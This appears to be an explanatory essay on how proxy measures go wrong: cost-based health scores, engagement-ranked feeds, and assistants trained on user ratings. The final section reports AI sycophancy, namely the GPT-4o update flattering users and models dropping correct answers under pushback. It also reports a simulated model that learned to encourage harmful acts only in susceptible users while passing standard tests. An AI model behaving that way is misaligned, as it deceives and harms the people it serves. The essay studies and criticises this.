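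Each substitution made sense at the time, and most depended on what data the company had or could afford. Nobody explicitly debated the ethics, although the consequences for borrowers had changed. CarCorp originally planned to match people with the dealers most likely to finance them, which would have given most applicants a chance, but under the later plan people scoring below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't claim that the original plan was clearly fairer, since matching on dealers' past decisions could have repeated the dealers' prejudices. One abandoned project can't show how often such drift does damage, but it makes the choice of cost in the health score easier to understand.

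How a label is expressed matters, as well as what it measures. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers for audit. A model that predicted how many dollars a person had misreported selected a very different set of people from one that predicted whether the amount exceeded a threshold.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long studied *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt the idea to computational systems and argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between a concept and its measure.

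"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects, and a health score that used predicted cost as a proxy for medical need shows why checking only one is not enough. The score had *face validity*, meaning that its results looked plausible, because sick people do generally cost more. It lacked full *content validity*, because costs reflect access to care as well as health. It also had a problem with *predictive validity*, which is how well a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Black and White patients with the same predicted cost differed in health. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure, and here sicker patients lost places in a care program to healthier ones. The other three aspects are whether a measure agrees with established measures of the same concept (*convergent validity*), whether it picks up other concepts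 by mistake (*discriminant validity*), and whether it supports reasonable hypotheses about the concept (*hypothesis validity*).

Only 18% of the patients identified for the scheme were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach cite as a sign of poor discriminant validity. That figure alone would probably have reassured an assessor, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and so would have seemed over-represented. But they were also considerably sicker on average, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and the problem shows up only when one compares the health of people with equal scores.

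Validity also differs from *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a test-based measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year, a jump that should make anyone suspicious of the measure. Medical costs, by contrast, are dangerous because they are well recorded, so a developer has little reason to doubt them.

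The framework is now used for more than scores about people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other systems' text. In every setting, construct validity is a matter of degree and requires argument, so an assessor can't establish it by ticking a box on a form.

### Checking a label before release

A developer with old claims and medical records could have scored past patients and made the health study's comparison before selling the program. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure based on the study. The playbook is largely for organisations with systems already running, but most of the procedure works equally well on historical data.

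The procedure starts from the decision that the score will inform. A manager may say that a program predicts "risk" without specifying the risk of what, or what anyone will do about it. For emergency department triage, the score should ideally predict whether a patient has a condition that needs immediate attention. The index that nearly every American emergency department uses also considers how many resources the patient is likely to need. At one medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the project team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. The index turned out to catch critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The decision also determines which errors matter most. Triage should above all avoid missing urgent cases, since an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm.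 Unnecessary selection matters more in a care scheme, where a wasted place deprives somebody else of help.

Next, the assessor lists the labels that are available and asks how a person comes to appear in each record. The *Playbook* gives these examples:

| Ideal outcome | Recorded label | What distorts the record |
|---|---|---|
| Need for extra care | Total cost of care | Lower spending on Black patients with the same needs |
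| Choosing to miss an appointment | Any missed appointment | Barriers to reaching the clinic |
| Onset of a disease | Diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Quality of the doctor, billing practices and insurance |
| Severity of knee arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Causes of pain in underserved groups that radiologists miss |

Missing entries need particular care. One organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The common approach, predicting high blood sugar results across all patients, treats anyone without a test as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test and applied it to everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk who had never been tested. Early results suggested that these were disproportionately patients of colour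 and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

The central check is a graph. The assessor groups people into score bands along the horizontal axis and plots each band's average on an independent measure of the ideal outcome on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group being compared. If one group's line is higher than another's, its members must be in greater need to get the same score. The groups might be defined by race, rural residence or language. If a threshold score triggers the decision, the comparison at that threshold matters most.

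*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision systems before deployment, sets three requirements for the independent measure. It must not depend on the training label or on the features behind that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. The first requirement makes a count of chronic conditions a poor test of a score trained on that count. Blood pressure or another clinical measurement would be better, if the model does not already use it.

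If the lines diverge, the developer should retrain the system on a label closer to the ideal outcome and draw the graph again. This does not always require much data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. If the lines diverge for every label, the remaining choices are to collect better data or not to use the score.

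### Since the health study

Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. Their *Playbook* reports that systems aimed at the wrong target were far more common than systems that had the right target but performed poorly for some groups. These organisations were not a random sample, so the finding doesn't give a rate for the industry. According to slides on the follow-up work published by the insurer SCAN Health Plan, nearly all the biases could be fixed by retraining on a less biased target, but a more basic obstacle was that organisations commonly did not know which algorithms they were using.

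A more recent audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), examined where the care-management score's errors were concentrated. It compared two simple models with the same inputs, one trained on cost and the other on the number of health conditions. Training on conditions instead of cost reduced the racial gap in prediction error by 0.47 on the scale of the illness outcome, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.58. The improvement was clear in two of the five patient groups, one of them marked by high blood pressure, so an overall average can hide where changing the label helps.

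This supports the original diagnosis, but it is probably not independent evidence from another hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset, which outside reanalyses are likely to use. This is also weak evidence about current practice. The researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the program, but a successful experiment on the manufacturer's data does not show that hospitals stopped using cost-based scores. When Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers about the findings in 2019, all declined to comment.

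### When nobody has recorded the ideal outcome

Neth's objection to other remedies applies here too: the procedure seems to require knowledge that developers lacked when they chose a proxy.

Often, though, an "unmeasured" outcome is just missing from the database and could still be measured. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used minimum height and weight as a stand-in for the strength its guards needed. The prison system could have tested applicants' strength directly. Checking a label also takes far fewer measurements than training on a new one, because a few hundred careful measurements may reveal a large gap between the label and the outcome. An expert takes between 2 and 15 minutes to label a medical image, which is too long for millions of images but manageable for a sample. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes a way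 to get more precise results from such a sample by combining it with the unlabelled records.

When no single measure is good enough, several flawed ones can still help if their flaws differ. A diagnosis of chronic illness requires a visit to a doctor, and a blood pressure reading exists only for patients who turned up, but both are much less distorted than spending. When several measures show a gap in the same direction, it is hard to attribute the gap to the faults of any one of them. People who never see a doctor will be missing from all of these records, so the true gap may be larger.

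Software that checks for label errors without an outside measure is a poor substitute for one. One method trains a model on the labels and flags the cases where its predictions disagree with them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this method on images after deliberately distorting the outlines for one group. The method detected moderate distortion, but it became less sensitive when the model also learned the systematic errors. Ordinary accuracy tests have the same problem. Passi and Barocas point out that if the training and test data contain the same mistakes, nobody can use those data to tell when the model is wrong.

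The objection is strongest where every available record comes from the same distorted process. American courts have used a score called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrest records include innocent people and omit most undetected crime. Comparing COMPAS with other scores won't expose this problem if those scores also rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between them would create a false sense of security.

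For cases without a defensible measure of need, *RISED* recommends a verdict of "diagnostic" instead of "fail", meaning the result is for information only until someone obtains a better measure. This describes the evidence accurately but is lenient as a rule for release. If a developer uses the training label itself as the measure of need, the accompanying software issues a warning and leaves the equity check out of the overall pass decision, so a system could pass without anyone having compared its scores with people's needs. When the score will decide who gets medical care or who goes to jail, it seems safer to treat a missing comparison as a reason to delay release.

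## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media feeds also use prediction scores, but to rank posts instead of people. The models behind them are trained to predict what each user will do next. *Engagement* is recorded user activity such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. Ranking by engagement leaves out how people feel afterwards and how they come to see one another.

### From predictions to a ranking

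When someone opens an app, the system gathers posts that it could show. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. With three signals, the formula might be

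score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected minutes of viewing.

The model learns the predictions from data, but people at the company choose the weights. In this invented example, a click and a minute of viewing each have a weight of 1, and only the weight on comments changes:

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | Expected minutes | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
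|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| An article mocking an ethnic group | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

The photos rank first at the lower comment weight and the article ranks first at the higher one, with the order changing at a weight of about 6.7. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. The formula also counts a furious comment the same as a kind one.

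In 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents, describes the point system the company used to measure the change's success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

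### Selecting posts that provoke

The most direct harm is that the ranking promotes posts that provoke people. This is hard to demonstrate because people who follow angry accounts would see angry posts under any ranking.

To separate the two causes, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is moderate.

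Twitter's A/B tests, randomised comparisons of two versions on real users, had already shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The tweets it chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. By this measure, participants liked the engagement ranking's tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD) but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD), so engagement was a passable proxy for what users said they wanted, except on politics.

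Ranking by what people say they want can create a different problem by filtering out the other political side. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility removed much of it and didn't fill the feed with the reader's own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates could get different results.

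### Creators, compulsive use and people outside the service

Creators learn which posts score well and make more of them. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but he also had first-hand experience of the incentive he described. Once creators have adapted, users can't avoid such posts just by switching to a chronological feed, because the newest posts will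 be of the same kind.

Treating every return visit as proof that the user benefits leads to compulsive use. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*. Lehman (2023) points out in *Machine Love* that if choices always reveal what people truly want, addiction is impossible by definition. He built a simulation in which an agent searches a grid for ways to meet its needs, remembers the most attractive source for each need and stays there until the need is satisfied. In one version he added sources of belonging that attract the agent strongly but satisfy it slowly. An agent following these rules will spend longer at such a source because it satisfies the need slowly, much as a lonely person might keep scrolling. The model illustrates how engagement can rise without a matching rise in well-being, but it contains no data on how many people this happens to.

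Ranking by engagement can also affect people who never use the service. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Other European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Voters without a Facebook account still have to choose among these parties, but engagement data won't show any harm to them because they don't generate any data.

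### Facebook's 2018 change

Mark Zuckerberg announced the meaningful social interactions (MSI) change in January 2018 as a way to improve users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos and reading professional content was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, so product managers would aim for interaction instead of relevant content. Zuckerberg expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

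Internal memos show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The company drew up the plan quickly that December, according to a report on the documents carried by the Californian broadcaster KEYT, and launched it early in 2018.

Facebook correctly predicted that the change would reduce many publishers' traffic and the time people spent on the site. The internal warnings about anger and division for which Hagey and Horwitz give dates all came after the launch. In the summer of 2018, repeated surveys by its data scientists found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. These surveys were a more direct measure than the engagement proxy, which was doing well. Tests that August, within eight months of the launch, showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of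 people using Facebook each day.

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Another internal memo described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Staff later concentrated on a ranking component called "downstream MSI", which boosted a post if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

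Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other content. Her April 2020 memo records that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the metric the change was meant to repair. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

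The surveys, tests and memos are documented internal evidence, but the headline claim that Facebook "got angrier" is the Journal's summary of them. The article cites no measurement of anger across the platform before and after the change. It does cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but the period measured began in autumn 2017, before the change, with the clashes over Catalan independence. The political parties' accounts are self-reports, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own negativity. Summaries by other outlets went further than the Journal. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021) relayed that the change did nothing to improve users' well-being, although the Journal had also reported a memo saying that users found content from close connections more meaningful.

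Facebook staff had claimed that the ranking rewarded outrage. The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded to a broader claim: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added, correctly, that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering the staff. He said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and mitigate such problems.

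### Experiments on real feeds

Unlike leaked memos, randomised experiments can establish whether a ranking changes what users think, at least among participants. Many of these experiments measure *affective polarization*, hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Academics ran several such experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by the academic side. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the researchers moved some consenting users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on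 the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* records that the researchers had hypothesised that the chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues. They detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. These precise results from large samples count against the idea that simply removing the algorithm, or the echo chamber, would calm people down. However, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed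 during the study period, so the control group in the chronological-feed experiment was not using the ordinary feed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the null results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

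Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, people were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization. While the algorithm was on, people started to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If people keep following such accounts, much of the algorithm's influence remains after it is switched off. This is a plausible explanation for why switching it off had no comparable effect, but it isn't certain, because the people who had chosen a chronological feed may also have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

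Other researchers have reranked specific kinds of content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for seven days. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Flagged posts had made up 10.6% of what people saw.

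When the extension moved these posts down people's feeds, those people became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more such posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are only narrowly distinguishable from zero. People's anger changed by about five points out of 100 while they were using the feed, but a survey afterwards detected no change. Time spent and sharing did not change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility largely because it promotes political posts in general.

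In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the longest of these experiments, which they ran on Facebook, Reddit and X around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between people's feelings about the two parties.

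Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Users reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD). The feed with added news reduced polarization about as much as any other but was among the worst for user experience, which a team measuring only polarization would have missed.

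These field experiments probably all miss how creators would adapt to a new ranking. A publisher has no reason to change its headlines because a few thousand scattered users have a different feed, and any changes it has already made reach the treatment and control groups alike. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopts a better ranking, since creators would then have an incentive to be constructive. This seems reasonable but is untested. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a different controlled experiment, in which the ranking responded to users over time. Rewarding engagement and personalizing results together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

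### Teenagers' mental health

Meta and YouTube lost verdicts in 2026 over harm to young users, but researchers still disagree about how much social media affects teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

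Correlations between phone use and well-being, or the lack of them, are hard to interpret because unhappy teenagers may use their phones more. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but their results also conflict. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports the effects stated in its title, while neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being.

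These results can all be true. The two null results come from swapping one feed for another, so they don't measure the effect of having a feed at all. An experiment that compares using Facebook with not using it tests the effect of the whole service, including messages, photos and lost sleep, so it can't show that engagement ranking is to blame. Participants in the feed experiments also came from adult survey panels, and a null result for middle-aged X users is weak evidence about 13-year-old girls on Instagram.

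A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority of users. Suppose a feed lowers well-being by 0.5 SD for one teenager in 20 and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by 0.025 SD, slightly less than the polarization effect Stray and colleagues barely detected with 9,386 people. On a service with ten million teenage users, half a million would be noticeably worse off.

Some evidence suggests that responses do vary this much. In 2020 Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After passive use of social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study was small and measured passing moods, not depression. Researchers could also use the argument about averages to explain away any null result. To test the argument, they have to say in advance which teenagers they expect to suffer and recruit enough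 of them to find out.

### What was foreseeable before each change

Facebook could have foreseen in 2017 that its new formula would favour provocative posts. The formula gave comments heavy weight regardless of their content, which made this outcome likely. A study published that year by William Brady and colleagues had also linked emotional language to the spread of moralised posts on social networks, although later attempts to replicate it gave mixed results. Staff could have applied the proposed weights to a week of old posts and read the few hundred that rose furthest. They would probably have noticed posts that thrived on angry comments, without exposing any users to the new ranking.

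The direction in which creators would adapt was also foreseeable, since publishers already depended on Facebook for traffic and Campbell's law describes how people respond to such pressure. No one could have foreseen how far they would go, and it would have been hard to predict that a Polish party would make 80% of its posts negative. But someone could have shown the formula to a few publishers and campaign managers and asked what they would do with it.

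By April 2020 the company no longer needed to forecast these harms, because it had users' complaints, the parties' accounts and early tests of a partial remedy. It still lacked an estimate of how much damage the remaining downstream component was doing, which a broad trial could have provided.

Harm to teenagers' mental health is much harder to predict. Designers of a feed meant to bring people back could have foreseen that some would use it compulsively, and that adolescents might be among them. They couldn't have predicted how many with any confidence, since researchers still disagree on the number. But the risk was reason enough to measure young and heavy users separately from the start.

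The political effects of X's feed were partly foreseeable. An earlier study had found that Twitter's first ranking algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content, and comparing the two feeds would have shown whether a later version did the same. The lasting change in whom people follow was much less obvious, and switching the algorithm off for existing users would not have revealed it. To detect it, researchers have to switch the algorithm on for people who have never had it, and such people are easiest to find before release.

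## Assistants and agents trained on ratings and scores

Training an assistant such as ChatGPT on users' approval directly changes what it writes. A feed can only rank posts that people have already written, so optimizing its ranking changes what gets written only after creators adapt.

Developers start with a language model that predicts text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a *reward signal* scores each answer, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, a reward model that predicts those ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers usually combine several signals and give each a weight.

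Approval is a proxy for benefit, but people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. Several of the reasons below appear in Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate an answer within moments, while bad advice may take months to cause harm. They also can't see everything the system did. A model trained to maximise approval may therefore learn *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

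John Schulman, who helped measure reward-model overoptimisation, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). A user who asks about their own business plan and rates the answer with a thumbs-up button has a stake in the plan that a paid rater doesn't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

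In late April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

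The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and it doesn't disclose how the reward signals were weighted or describe the primary one. The memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

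Two changes to a reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 0.50 lower on approval. If a developer adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still scores 0.05 higher overall. If the developer instead cuts the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.7, the frank answer scores 0.14 higher. With both changes it scores 0.01 lower, and training begins to favour flattery.

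OpenAI had a series of checks for new models:

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers worried about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
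| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no results |
| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) | Severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, in the most advanced models and risky new products | OpenAI does not say whether it ran these |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

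None of the release checks specifically tracked sycophancy, and the expert testers did not explicitly flag it. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

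A few testers were uneasy about an update that had good results, but OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

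The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked, because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward signal. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval whether or not its advice has improved, just as the health score did well when tested on cost. The testers' judgement was vague, but it didn't come from those ratings.

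Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, finds the decision understandable. He estimates that a release team has hundreds of measurements to look at, and people who spend their careers raising such numbers can easily come to think they cover everything. He disagrees with some respected people in AI who suspected that OpenAI had made the model flatter users on purpose. One reason is that staff who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him that keeping users hooked is not among their concerns. These staff have an interest in saying so, but this training process could produce flattery without anyone intending it.

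### What earlier research had found

Research on sycophancy had been public since 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that language models tended to side with users who introduced themselves as holding a particular view. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed and asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

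To find out whether human ratings were partly responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic used in training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which answer human raters had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

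Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and truthful answers that didn't. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more ratings from non-experts might not solve the problem.

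Optimising for this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy during reinforcement learning, but reduced two forms when the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

Later work casts further doubt on how much ratings contribute to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that developers use earlier in training, and found that the preference data were not consistently more sycophantic. OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up signal contributed,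 and these results don't rule that out. But they suggest that a developer can't prevent sycophancy just by leaving ratings out.

### Simulated training on user feedback

Williams and colleagues tested a method much closer to what OpenAI later did. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

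Most real people would not reward a therapist for such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while advising everyone else appropriately. This earned the highest total approval, because a single style of advice would have displeased one group or the other.

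Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved models' test results but did not reduce the harmful advice by much. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

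The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The background notes also made susceptible users easy to identify by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without this hint. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but they can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

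OpenAI could thus have foreseen the direction of the problem in April 2025. It would have been much harder to predict how strongly a new mixture of signals would push the model, but the company didn't need to, because staff could have asked the old and new versions the test questions that Sharma and colleagues had published and compared the answers. This would probably have caught a change that was obvious within days of release, but it might well miss harm to a small group. To look for that harm, a team would have to write test conversations in which the user is lonely, dependent or in crisis, and check whether the model advises these users differently from everyone else.

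### What flattering answers do to people

Flattery would do little harm if people discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants to test whether people do discount it.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read an answer taking one of these positions. Those who read the supportive answer rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

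In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version made them rate themselves about one point more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. That version was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may help explain the result.

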